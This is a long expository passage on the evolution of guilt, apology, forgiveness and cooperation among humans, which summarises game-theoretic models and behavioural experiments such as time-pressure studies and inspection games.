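If guilt only makes people feel the real consequences of an act in advance, it would give the lone forager no reason to hold back, because nobody will ever know about the honey. Selection should then favour guilt that fades when nobody is around, unless guilt that persists has some other benefit.

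### Being chosen as a partner

The economist Robert Frank proposed such a benefit in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He thought that emotions such as guilt and love commit people to cooperating even when they would gain more by cheating, and that others therefore seek such people out for joint ventures. Ramsey and Deem set out his argument and its difficulties in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*.

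Suppose two people can trade on each other's behalf in distant camps where neither can check on the other. If both are honest, each gains four units. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains six, and someone without a partner gains one. People refuse to work with someone who cheats when nobody can check, if they recognize her. If she passes as honest a fraction f of the time, she averages 6f + (1 − f), or 1 + 5f. While cheaters are rare, honest people average about four units, so they do better as long as f is below 0.6. Honesty that nobody can check then benefits the honest person because it leads others to choose her.

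Frank's account then depends on how well people can judge each other. He suggested that they might rely on reputations earned by consistently resisting temptation, or on involuntary facial expressions of emotion that are hard to fake. Ramsey and Deem find problems with both. Researchers have found little evidence that guilt has a distinctive expression, although some other social emotions do. A reputation reflects what people did, whatever they felt, so it could favour sympathy or fear as easily as guilt. Ramsey and Deem add that tracking many people's reputations takes complex mental abilities, which probably evolved only after people were already living in complex cooperative groups. If so, Frank's explanation based on reputation would assume part of what he wanted to explain.

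Reputation also doesn't reflect acts that nobody sees. Someone who cheats only when she expects to go unseen has the same public record as an honest person, unless she misjudges the risk and is caught.

In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) argues that when cooperation depends on sharing food, it makes sense to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. Once people choose partners this way, displays of trustworthiness and the preference for them could reinforce each other over generations. But motives are hard to see, so a display is reliable only if it requires some sacrifice. He thinks people often show their commitment by correcting and punishing others. If so, the punishers in Gavrilets and Richerson's model could recover some of their losses by attracting better partners. The hypocrite who scolds others about honey and eats her own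 in secret could benefit in the same way, unless people who scold really do tend to show restraint.

### Apologizing after a mistake

Guilt can also work as a signal after an offence. Rosenstock and O'Connor modelled this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players sometimes make mistakes. The table gives a player's payoff in each round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
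| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

After each round, the same two players meet again with probability n, so they play 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, or 20 rounds when n is 0.95. In each round, a player has a small chance, a, of doing the opposite of what they intended.

Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the encounter. Guilt-prone players do the same, except that they apologize when they defect by mistake and forgive anyone who apologizes. Fakers always defect and always apologize.

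Grim triggers cope well with defectors but badly with accidents. If each player slips 1 percent of the time, about a third of 20-round encounters between two grim triggers will include a slip, after which the relationship breaks down for good. Guilt-prone players avoid this, but fakers can exploit their forgiveness. The model counters fakers in two ways. Every apology lowers the apologizer's payoff by c, and a faker's apology convinces the partner only with probability p, whereas a guilt-prone player's always does. After one apology, a guilt-prone player can return to a long cooperative relationship, while a faker gets another chance to cheat and then has to apologize again.

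In an encounter that lasts ten rounds on average, with a slip rate of 1 percent and p at 0.95, fakers cannot spread among guilt-prone players if an apology takes 0.5 units. A guilt-prone player then earns an average of 19.85 units against another guilt-prone player, while a faker earns 18.71. If an apology takes only 0.1 units, fakers can spread, because a faker earns 22.67 units and a guilt-prone player earns 19.89.

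A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using a different strategy cannot invade a population that uses it. The payoff formulas in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad* imply that guilt-prone players are stable against fakers when

c > 2(1 − n) / (1 − nq) − 1

Here q is p(1 − a) + a, the chance that a partner who trusts a faker in one round will still do so in the next. Each round of trust gives the faker about two extra units, and the expected number of such rounds is 1/(1 − nq). The next table shows how many units a person must lose by apologizing when a is 0.01.

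| Average number of rounds | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 20 | none needed | 0.03 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 50 | none needed | none needed | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Long relationships keep fakers out because they give partners more chances to see through a false apology. If every fake apology succeeds, keeping fakers out requires apologizers to give up more than one unit, however long the relationship lasts.

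Guilt-prone players must also resist the other three strategies. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that they do so under most of the conditions examined, if apologizing reduces a player's payoff only slightly and encounters are long. But unconditional defection is always stable too, so the stability of guilt does not show that it would evolve. To estimate how likely that was, they ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations for each setting, leaving out grim triggers. With an average of 20 rounds and a probability p of 0.95 that a fake apology succeeds, a payoff loss of just over 0.03 is enough for stability, but guilt-prone players took over most often when the loss was 0.4. With p at 0.9, they did so most often at a loss of 0.2. When p was below 0.9, increasing the loss only made guilt less likely to evolve.

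In the model, fakers foolishly keep apologizing, at a price, after their partner has stopped believing them. In the ten-round example with a price of 0.5, a faker who stopped apologizing at that point would earn about 20.2 units, more than the guilt-prone player. The minimum price needed to keep such fakers out would be about 0.56 instead of 0.38.

Partners in the model also notice every defection, so it explains guilt over discovered offences well, but guilt sometimes drives people to confess offences nobody knew about. Suppose a relationship is worth nine more units to the offender and apologizing loses her 0.5 units. If her partner would accept an apology even after discovering the offence, she should say nothing, because she may never have to apologize. If her partner forgives only people who confess first, confessing is better when the chance of discovery is above about 6 percent. Guilt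 over a secret offence is therefore most useful when the offence is likely to be discovered.

These calculations don't require anyone to feel guilty. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept this, and reason that because guilt leads people to apologize and make amends, conditions that reward those behaviours would also favour guilt. They leave open how apologizing and forgiving first came to go together.

### Guilt that depends on the partner

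Feeling guilty towards an unrepentant cheat may only add to a person's losses. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, modelled two kinds of guilt to study this problem. Agents with non-social guilt feel guilty after defecting, whatever their partner feels. Agents with social guilt feel it only if their partner feels guilty too, and they give up a small part of their payoff to find out. Both kinds of agent defect in the first round. If they feel guilty, they punish themselves and cooperate from then on.

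The table gives the payoffs over ten rounds when cooperating takes one unit from an agent and gives its partner two. Self-punishment takes one unit, and each check on the partner's feelings takes 0.1.

| Agent | Against an unemotional defector | Against either kind of guilt-prone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social guilt | −10 | 8 |
| Social guilt | −1 | 7.9 |

An unemotional defector earns 18 units from an agent with non-social guilt but nothing from one with social guilt. Non-social guilt therefore failed in a population of 100 where anyone could meet anyone. Social guilt could spread if agents lost few units by checking, and it did best when they lost about as many units by punishing themselves as by cooperating. With a lighter penalty, agents that felt guilty but kept defecting had the advantage. Even when social guilt did best, agents with non-social guilt could replace those with social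 guilt because they lost nothing by checking. Defectors could then replace the agents with non-social guilt, and social guilt could return.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed agents on networks, where each played with and copied only its neighbours. On a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, guilt and cooperation succeeded across a much wider range of costs, and non-social guilt survived in some conditions. Non-social guilt did better on networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had far more connections than the rest. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, it became fairly common there at every cost of guilt and checking they tried. Guilt-prone agents clustered with each other and with cooperators, which protected them from defectors.

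Non-social guilt is closer to an internalized norm, since it does not depend on what the partner feels. The model suggests that people who feel it need to deal mostly with others like themselves, but do not need reputations that follow them from one partner to the next. However, the model's agents read each other's feelings perfectly, so none can fake guilt, although an agent can feel guilty and keep defecting.

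### Why anyone would forgive

Ramsey and Deem argue that earlier theories explained how guilt restrains people but neglected what happens after an offence. A person who feels guilty may confess, submit to punishment and punish herself. Proneness to guilt is also correlated with depression and anxiety. Because her neighbours could exploit her confession or punish her severely, guilt could benefit her only if they were inclined to take her back.

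Ramsey and Deem think the inclination to forgive came from empathy. Many animals have simple forms of empathy, while guilt may be unique to humans, so empathy probably evolved first. When people see someone in distress, they tend to feel distress themselves, become less angry and try to relieve the suffering. Forgiving an offender who feels guilty therefore relieves both parties. They suggest that empathy also limits what groups demand from people who apologize. In the game models, guilt cannot evolve if apologizing demands too much of the offender, but the models do not explain what limits those demands.

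Empathy could equally benefit someone who only pretends to be distressed. Ramsey and Deem cite evidence that psychopaths reoffend at high rates but are especially successful at getting parole. They think this kind of deception would have been harder in a small community, where people remembered what others had done and could share what they knew. They also think that confessing and making amends are credible signs of guilt, even without a facial expression, because they are risky and take effort. On this account, empathy explains why people forgive, but such amends and a lasting reputation are still needed to stop people from benefiting by faking guilt.

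### Whether the emotion is guilt or shame

In *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, Kurth (2023) replies that Ramsey and Deem have not separated guilt from shame. Much of the evidence that guilt leads to repair and shame to withdrawal comes from one questionnaire. Its guilt questions tend to describe constructive reactions, and its shame questions describe unhealthy ones. Studies using other methods have found little difference between guilt and shame in how far people think they broke a moral standard, feel responsible or focus on what they did. In the mock-jury experiments that Ramsey and Deem cite, remorse tended to reduce sentences. But some of the remorseful defendants cried or kept their eyes down, which Kurth thinks looks more like shame.

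Kurth also thinks that shame evolved before guilt, from submissive displays that discouraged dominant animals from attacking. If empathy already led groups to take back ashamed offenders, selection would have only weakly favored a second painful emotion with much the same purpose. He proposes that guilt is learned, and that it became useful as people moved from small communities into large ones, where gossip and scolding worked less well. He points out that guilt appears later in childhood than shame, that it has few apparent precursors in other primates, and that some small-scale cultures have no word for it.

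None of this is decisive, because people can feel emotions they have no word for, and evolved traits can appear late in development, as beards do. But Kurth's proposal reverses the usual explanation, because constant sanction in small groups would have favoured shame, and guilt would have spread where such sanction was failing.

### Whether guilt tracks an audience

Shame seems closely tied to what other people think. Kurth cites the philosopher Heidi Maibom, who argues that someone who looks ashamed shows others that she knows she has failed to meet their expectations and feels bad about it.

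An emotion tied to public expectations could work as an inner penalty, since it would help people recognize which acts might damage their standing. But people would not necessarily feel it when they acted in secret. A conditional cheater could know exactly what her neighbours would think of her and feel no shame as long as they never found out.

Whether guilt depends on an audience is less clear. Ramsey and Deem describe the psychologist Daniel Batson's view that people feel guilty about violating norms they personally value, which would explain why they sometimes only pretend to follow other norms. On this view, secrecy should make little difference to guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a finding that people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders. Some researchers have concluded that guilt responds especially to the threat of separation or exclusion,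 in which case it should weaken when nobody can find out. But people may feel guiltier about harming their own group simply because they care more about its members.

Researchers could compare these explanations by having people rate their guilt and shame about the same acts while varying the harm to the victim and the chance of discovery. If guilt depends mainly on harm, the forager should feel guilty about the honey when her campmates are hungry, even though they will never know about it. If it depends on the chance of discovery, she should feel less guilty the further she is from camp.

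## Cooperation as a default learned where encounters repeat

People are often generous to strangers they never expect to see again, even though guilt that protects a relationship seems to be of no use there. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a place she will never revisit. The law doesn't require the tip, nobody she knows is watching, and the waiter will have no chance to repay her.

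According to the mismatch hypothesis, she tips because human psychology evolved in small groups where people kept meeting the same partners. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, compare this with people's tendency to fear snakes and spiders more than cars and guns, which are more dangerous today. They also report two objections. Foragers probably did meet strangers, for example through trade and feuds. And people can tell repeated encounters from one-off ones, since they give more when others can see them and less when a relationship is about to end.

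In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) proposed a version in which strangers can be common and people can read the signs that they will not meet someone again. But the signs are never certain, and wrongly concluding that an encounter won't be repeated harms a person much more than wrongly expecting that it will.

### Two mistakes with unequal costs

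Suppose the forager meets a stranger at a waterhole. Sharing her honey takes one unit from her and gives the stranger three. If the two meet again, they will have ten encounters on average. The stranger plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the forager's previous move. The table gives the forager's total payoff.

| The forager's strategy | They never meet again | They meet ten times |
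|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 20 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from choosing wrongly | 1 | 17 |

If r is the chance that they will meet again, tit-for-tat is better when 17r is greater than 1 − r, which means r is above about 5.6 percent. She should therefore share even if she is 94 percent sure she will never see the stranger again. The threshold rises to 11 percent if only half of strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. If continuing relationships lasted only two rounds on average, the threshold would be 50 percent even with a cooperative stranger.

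Delton and colleagues tested this logic on 500 simulated agents, paired at random. Each pair played either a one-shot or a repeated game, and each agent received a noisy cue about which type of game it was in. An agent played tit-for-tat if the cue exceeded its inherited threshold, and otherwise always defected. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and the thresholds sometimes mutated. The simulations ran for 10,000 generations under 750 combinations of settings, with one-shot games making up 10 to 90 percent of all games.

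In the vast majority of the simulation's settings, agents evolved to cooperate even with partners they would never meet again. Krasnow and Delton add that in most of the few settings where this failed, cooperation also failed in repeated games. Neither group selection nor reputation can explain the result, because groups did not compete and nobody outside a pair could learn what happened in it.

The less clear the cues are, the more generous the agents should be. With the payoffs in the table and half of all games one-shot, an agent with the best threshold would cooperate in about 99 percent of one-shot games at the simulation's noisiest setting, 66 percent at the middle setting and 29 percent at the clearest. If the cues were twice as clear as that, the figure would be under 1 percent.

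In a reply to critics, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argued that a mind which is generous without anticipating any payoff is "anything but Machiavellian". That is a fair description of the agents' motive, since they are biased towards cooperating and need not calculate anything. But the bias leads them to act much as a well-informed conditional cheater would, and it gives them no reason to cooperate once they are sure a game is one-shot.

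Raihani and Bshary apply the same reasoning to mistakes about being watched. The forager can lose far more if somebody sees her cheat than she gains from cheating in secret, so foragers like her might evolve to feel watched even when they are alone. That feeling would keep them honest on most trips, even without any commitment to sharing.

### Zefferman's objection

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argues that much of this simulation's result comes from limiting its agents to two strategies. According to the folk theorem, a set of findings in game theory, almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable when people meet often enough and refuse to cooperate with anyone who departs from it. Repeated meetings can therefore sustain either sharing between strangers or a custom of never sharing at a first meeting. Similarly, Boyd and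 Richerson's punishers could sustain a wasteful custom, such as a camp pouring away its honey.

Cooperating at once is not always the best reply, even to a cooperative partner. Suppose the stranger at the waterhole forgives a single refusal. A forager who refuses at first and cooperates from then on gets 21 units over ten encounters, compared with 20 for sharing at once. She also saves a unit if they never meet again. Delton and colleagues' agents could not use this strategy, because any agent that defected in the first round had to defect for the rest of the game.

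This kind of suspicion can destroy cooperation altogether. Tit-for-tat does poorly against a suspicious player because each keeps retaliating for the other's last refusal to cooperate. A more forgiving strategy does better and spreads, but suspicious players then exploit its forgiveness and take over. They never cooperate with each other because neither will cooperate first.

Zefferman reran all 750 combinations with other strategies added. He kept the assumptions that favoured cooperation, including a starting population that cooperated whenever the cues suggested a repeated game. Cooperation in one-shot games then varied widely and could virtually disappear. He concludes that learning the local norm is better than cooperating automatically. If groups settle on different norms, competition between groups will favour the more cooperative ones, so his alternative depends on group competition,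 as do the models of Gintis and of Gavrilets and Richerson.

### The defence and the rival predictions

In the title of their 2014 reply to Zefferman, Delton and Krasnow called his work an independent replication of theirs. Two years later, Krasnow and Delton defended the theory by distinguishing why a psychological mechanism evolved from the information it uses. Sexual attraction evolved because it led people to fertile partners, but men are still attracted to women who use contraception, because attraction responds to cues such as age and health. Likewise, generosity could have evolved through repeated exchange and still depend on whether a stranger seems pleasant.

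This explains how cooperation could carry over from repeated games to one-shot games, but it doesn't address Zefferman's main point, which is his doubt that repetition reliably produces cooperation. Krasnow and Delton assume an evolved psychology of reciprocity and note that supporters of group selection accept this assumption too.

Krasnow, Delton and their colleagues also dispute the need for group selection to explain punishment. Earlier models usually made each agent either a punisher or a non-punisher. When the researchers let agents vary by degree in their willingness to punish, punishment evolved in groups of up to 25 without group selection. It evolved because punished agents went on to cooperate with the punisher, and because agents lived long enough for that to matter. Unlike in Gavrilets and Richerson's model, sanctions here benefit the individual who imposes them, but only if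 offender and punisher keep dealing with each other.

The mismatch account predicts that ancestral groups whose members met repeatedly nearly always became cooperative, and that generosity to strangers is widespread among humans. Zefferman's account predicts that these groups varied greatly, and that people treat strangers as local custom requires. He points out that behaviour in economic games differs substantially between societies. But Raihani and Bshary cite later studies that found about as much variation within a culture as earlier work had found between cultures, apparently because of local ecology and population. They add that a psychology shaped by competition between groups should favour fellow members, so it is unclear why it would make anyone generous to an unidentified laboratory partner.

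### Acting on intuition or paying to think

Delton and colleagues' agents can misjudge a one-shot game but cannot deliberate about it. Bear and Rand (2016) gave their agents that option in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*. A share p of games is repeated, and the rest are one-shot and anonymous. Intuition takes no time or attention but gives the same response in every game. Deliberation identifies the game correctly but takes an amount of time and attention that varies from one occasion to the next.

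*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates the model before extending it. Cooperating takes c from an agent and gives b to its partner. In a repeated game, two agents who both cooperate each gain b − c. If only one cooperates, both get nothing, because the cooperator soon stops. In a one-shot game, an agent only loses c by cooperating.

Suppose that everyone else cooperates in repeated games. An agent that cooperates by default gains b − c in a share p of its games and loses c in the others. This is better than defecting by default when p(b − c) is greater than (1 − p)c, which simplifies to

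p > c/b.

If b is four and c is one, a cooperative default is stable only if at least a quarter of games are repeated. But a selfish default is stable however many games are repeated, because a lone cooperator among defectors gains nothing in repeated games and loses c in one-shot games.

For cases where both defaults are stable, Bear and colleagues compare what each would earn in a population split evenly between them. If deliberating reduces a player's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from zero to one unit, the cooperative default earns more when p² + 3p is greater than 1, which means p above about 0.30. At a p of 0.5, default cooperators average 0.88 units per game and default defectors average 0.50.

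A cooperative agent gains from deliberating only when the game is one-shot, where it saves c. It does not know beforehand which game it is in, so its expected gain is c times the chance of a one-shot game, or c(1 − p). The agent deliberates whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than that amount.

| Share of games repeated (p) | Default that selection favours | Most it is worth paying to deliberate | Cooperation in one-shot games |
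|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Selfish | 0 | 0% |
| 0.40 | Cooperative | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.60 | Cooperative | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.80 | Cooperative | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.95 | Cooperative | 0.05 | 95% |

The favoured cooperator in this model defects as soon as it recognizes a one-shot game, because deliberating and then cooperating anyway would waste the effort of deliberating. Agents cooperate most with strangers where repeated dealings are most common, because there they have the least reason to deliberate.

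Bear and colleagues also modelled deliberation that is sometimes wrong. A mistaken agent may defect in a repeated game and lose b − c, which is three units here. If deliberation is right nine times out of ten, it brings no net benefit once at least 75 percent of games are repeated. Agents then cooperate every time because, as in Delton and colleagues' model, the risk of losing a lasting partner outweighs the small saving from defecting. In another version, intuition could pick up cues about the type of game. When repeated games were common enough, selection favoured agents that ignored these cues and cooperated everywhere.

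Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that Bear and Rand's model leaves no room for altruists. In the model, people who still wanted to cooperate after recognizing a one-shot game would earn less than defectors and die out. Myrseth and Wollbrant think altruism is so well established that a useful model must be able to produce it. This is a good reason not to treat the model as a complete account of human kindness, but Bear and Rand are trying to explain cooperation in one-shot games, which is itself often used as evidence for altruism.

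A later version of the model does favour some cooperation even when agents deliberate. In Mosleh and Rand (2018), *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, agents met and copied only their neighbours on a network. When they had fewer neighbours, cooperators tended to cluster, and agents that deliberated in one-shot games were more likely to cooperate. With b = 4 and c = 1, cooperation prevailed at every value of p if agents had fewer than four neighbours. An agent that switched to defecting would soon have been surrounded by other defectors.

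### When thinking makes selfish agents cooperate

Bear and Rand concluded that selection never favours agents that are selfish by default and use deliberation to cooperate. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) showed that this conclusion depends on how the fitness lost by deliberating varies.

Suppose, for example, that p is 0.2, b is four and c is one, and that everyone defects by default. Deliberation can help an agent identify repeated games, where cooperating would earn three units, but only if the partner deliberates too. Its value is therefore 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units multiplied by the share of agents who deliberate. If the burden of deliberating is spread evenly across agents from zero to one unit, and everyone starts out deliberating, only 60 percent will find it worth continuing. Its value then drops to 0.36 units,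 so more of them stop, and eventually nobody deliberates.

Suppose instead that deliberating usually takes 0.3 units but takes a full unit one time in ten. If agents deliberate only on the other nine occasions, deliberating is worth 0.54 units. That is more than the 0.3 units it usually takes and less than the full unit it sometimes takes, so they have no reason to change. These agents defect when they are too busy to deliberate, and cooperate when they deliberate and find that the relationship will last.

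In an earlier seminar abstract, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) say that such agents can evolve when the payoff lost by deliberating follows a distribution with a hump in the middle, such as a normal distribution. Nobody knows which distribution is realistic. They also describe equilibria in which agents do not deliberate but wait to see whether the game continues, like the suspicious forager who shares only from the second meeting. Deliberation can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, but either way it leads agents to do what benefits them, so a selfish agent that deliberates still cheats when cheating benefits it.

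### Experiments with time pressure

Psychologists have tested the idea of a cooperative default by controlling how long people take to decide. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* explains that some participants must answer quickly, while others must think for a while first. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people cooperated more under conditions that favoured intuition. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* summarizes the explanation that people learn to cooperate without thinking because daily life usually rewards cooperation.

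*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined the results of 67 studies, with 17,647 participants in total. The studies used time limits and other methods to encourage intuition or deliberation. Encouraging intuition led to 17.3 percent more cooperation in games where defecting always earned more, but made no significant difference where cooperating could be profitable. Bear and Rand's model predicts this pattern, since thinking should change people's behaviour only when their default is a mistake.

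In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 preregistered replications of one of the original experiments. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more. However, about two thirds of the people under time pressure answered too late. Among those who kept to the time limits, the fast group contributed about 10 points more, but this comparison is unreliable because people who manage to answer quickly may be more cooperative to begin with. Mosleh and Rand defend the original claim, citing a later preregistered experiment that solved the problem of late answers and found more cooperation under time pressure.

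In a 2020 meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, Kvarven and colleagues found that intuition increased cooperation overall, but by much less than earlier meta-analyses had reported. When they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, they found no clear effect. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that they ought to be generous, so those six experiments are weak evidence about what people do when they merely lack time to think.

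Other results point in the opposite direction. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that participants chose more selfishly under extreme time pressure and when they were mentally depleted. It suggests that people need at least a moment's thought to notice that an unfamiliar game resembles a situation where they usually cooperate. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people cooperated less when they had to do a second mental task at the same time.

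Together, these studies give little support to a general rule that thinking makes people selfish. This weakens the claim that most people cooperate by default and defect on reflection. It matters less for Delton and colleagues' theory, which makes no prediction about decision speed.

### Being trusted for not calculating

In Bear and Rand's model, people avoid deliberating because it takes time and attention. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, propose that other people may also reward them for not deliberating. A forager who agrees to share before asking how big the nest is seems more trustworthy than one who asks first. Trivers similarly argued in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may later lead him to cheat.

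Hoffman and colleagues describe a repeated game. In each round, one player receives an envelope stating how much she would gain by defecting. She can open it or leave it closed before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees both choices and then decides whether to continue the relationship.

Suppose the player earns one unit each time she cooperates, and if her partner is willing to continue, there is a 90 percent chance of another round. Defecting usually earns her two units, but in one round out of ten it earns her 20. The next table gives her expected total.

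| Player's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look, and cooperate unless the temptation is large | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Always defect | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If her partner objects only to defection, the player does best by looking in the envelope each time and defecting when the temptation is large, but if her partner leaves as soon as she looks, she does best by keeping it closed. Cooperation without looking is then stable because she expects ten units from the relationship, more than the average temptation of 3.8. Cooperation with looking would be stable only if the relationship were worth more than the largest temptation, which is 20.

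The partner has good reason to care whether a player looks. If each act of cooperation gives him one unit and each defection takes 12 from him, a player who defects in only one round out of ten leaves him 0.3 units worse off per round on average. By the time he sees her defect, he has already lost the 12 units, so avoiding people who look is safer. Hoffman and colleagues also ran simulations in which more successful strategies spread, and cooperation without looking often became established under the conditions the theory predicts.

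In a variation on the game, the envelope shows whether the two players are likely to meet again. People might then evolve or learn not to consider whether anyone can reward them, because others trust those who do not check. This would explain cooperation in one-shot anonymous games without assuming that the players misunderstand their situation. It also leads to predictions that an explanation based only on saving effort would not. People should trust quick cooperators more than hesitant ones, and they do judge someone who returns a lost wallet without hesitation more favourably than someone who hesitates first. They also cooperate more with a person who helped somebody else when she believed that nobody could repay her.

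The theory works only if others can tell when someone is calculating whether to cooperate. Hoffman and colleagues consider this more realistic than Frank's assumption that emotions commit people to their future actions, because questions, slow answers and enlarged pupils can give a calculating person away. But no one is watching the forager when she is alone with the honey. If she could calculate in private and still seem spontaneous in company, she would eat the honey and keep her partners' trust. The theory applies to her only if people cannot easily switch such calculation on and off, perhaps because often weighing up private opportunities makes it harder to respond without hesitation in public.

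### Defaults and values under reflection

A default and a value can produce the same quick decision to cooperate, but a person acting on a default stops cooperating once she realizes that this particular act will bring her nothing. If she values cooperation, she still has a reason to cooperate, as the definition of internalization requires.

The forager can think about the honey all the way back to camp, so deliberating takes almost no extra effort. The kind of cooperator favoured in Bear and Rand's model would realise that nobody will ever know, and would eat it. Their model explains snap decisions, such as whether to help a stranger who has dropped something, better than it explains honesty in people who have had hours to plan a theft. The forager in Delton and colleagues' model might still carry the honey home after long thought, but only because she could not rule out being found out,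 whereas a forager who has learned not to look would never ask whether anyone will know.

People may learn their default way of treating others from their own dealings rather than inherit it. If so, someone who grows up where cheats usually prosper should have a more selfish default. Researchers can test this by changing the rules people live under and watching how they treat strangers afterwards. If defaults are learned this way, reputation can shape them within a lifetime, without selection for a conscience.

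Time-pressure experiments cannot easily distinguish a default from a value, because they measure only how much thinking changes behaviour. Someone who cooperates both immediately and after reflection might hold a value, but does not contribute to the measured change. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used a method that can identify such people in the seven studies of *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, where participants gave a quick first answer and could then reconsider. Based on the results, Bago and colleagues rejected the view that people usually need deliberation to correct a selfish or a generous impulse. People who remain generous after reconsidering may hold a value, or they may never have worked out that defecting would earn them more.

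## What people do after sanctions are removed

Researchers disagree about how living under enforced rules changes what people do where nobody enforces them. Enforcement might make cooperation a habit that persists where nobody can punish them, or it might replace their own reasons for cooperating, so that they behave worse once it stops. For example, a forager whose camp scolded every lapse might bring honey home from a distant trip out of habit, or she might not, because she had come to think that honesty was her neighbours' business to enforce.

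### Twenty minutes of practice

*Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) tested the habit hypothesis on 96 people at a Harvard laboratory. Participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a series of partners. Two cooperators earned four units each per round, and two defectors earned one each. In one version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned five units, and each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round. In the other version, the defector earned six, and the chance of another round was 1 in 8.

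In the first version, defecting against a cooperative partner gains one unit. If the partner then stops cooperating, the defector loses three units a round for an average of seven more rounds, or 21 units in total. In the second version, defecting gains two units but loses only about 0.4. As expected, most people in the first version learned to cooperate and most in the second learned to defect.

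After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, everyone played the same one-shot anonymous games. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 percent on average, and people from the other version gave 9.5 percent. In a game where a stranger entrusted them with money, people from the cooperative version returned 33.7 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for the others.

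The recipient in a dictator game does nothing, so the giver doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do. But people who have just met many defectors might still assume that the recipient is selfish and deserves little. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had not played the earlier games. Participants gave 27.4 percent after the cooperative version and 16.5 percent after the other version. Peysakhovich and Rand could not completely rule out an effect of beliefs about the recipient, but they think the games probably changed how people wanted to behave.

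The change was concentrated among people who relied on intuition. Participants attempted three puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers. In one, two people's ages add up to 28 and one is 20 years older than the other. The younger is four, though many people say eight. The earlier games clearly affected giving among the 65 participants who got at least one puzzle wrong. They had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right, as the theory of cooperative defaults predicts.

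The experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so it cannot show whether practice in cooperating made people more generous or practice in defecting made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans would normally behave like the cooperative group. If they are right, the difference between the groups arose mostly because practice in defecting made people less generous.

### Inspectors instead of partners

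In those games, the only penalty for defecting came from the partner. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) asked in *From good institutions to good norms* whether penalties imposed from above have the same effect. They put 516 Americans into online groups of three for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 140 points and could contribute some to a common pool. The pool grew by 20 or 50 percent and the players shared it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 or 0.5 points for each point she put in.

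Some groups had no inspections. In the others, each player had a 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent chance of being inspected each round. An inspected player lost 1.5 points for each point she had held back. Even at 20 percent, holding back a point saved at least 0.5 points and led to an average fine of 0.3, so a player who cared only about points would have contributed nothing. Yet players contributed an average of about 83 percent of their endowment in groups with inspections, compared with 46 percent in groups without them. Raising the chance of inspection above 5 percent made little difference.

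Sanctions evidently don't have to be constant, or make cheating unprofitable, to change what people do. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports a similar result with small fines and suggests that they may work by drawing attention to misbehaviour.

The participants then played a dictator game with new partners and no inspectors. They also played a game in which they could pay to punish a stranger who had taken money from someone else. The order of the two games varied across participants. The table gives the average share of the money that dictators gave away in both sets of experiments.

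| Experiment | After cooperative games or inspections | After the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Rand, laboratory | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Peysakhovich and Rand, online | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, everyone | 32.4% | 25.3% |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, dictator game first | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, dictator game second | 28.1% | 25.5% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. One short game in between may have weakened the effect, although the evidence that the order mattered was weak.

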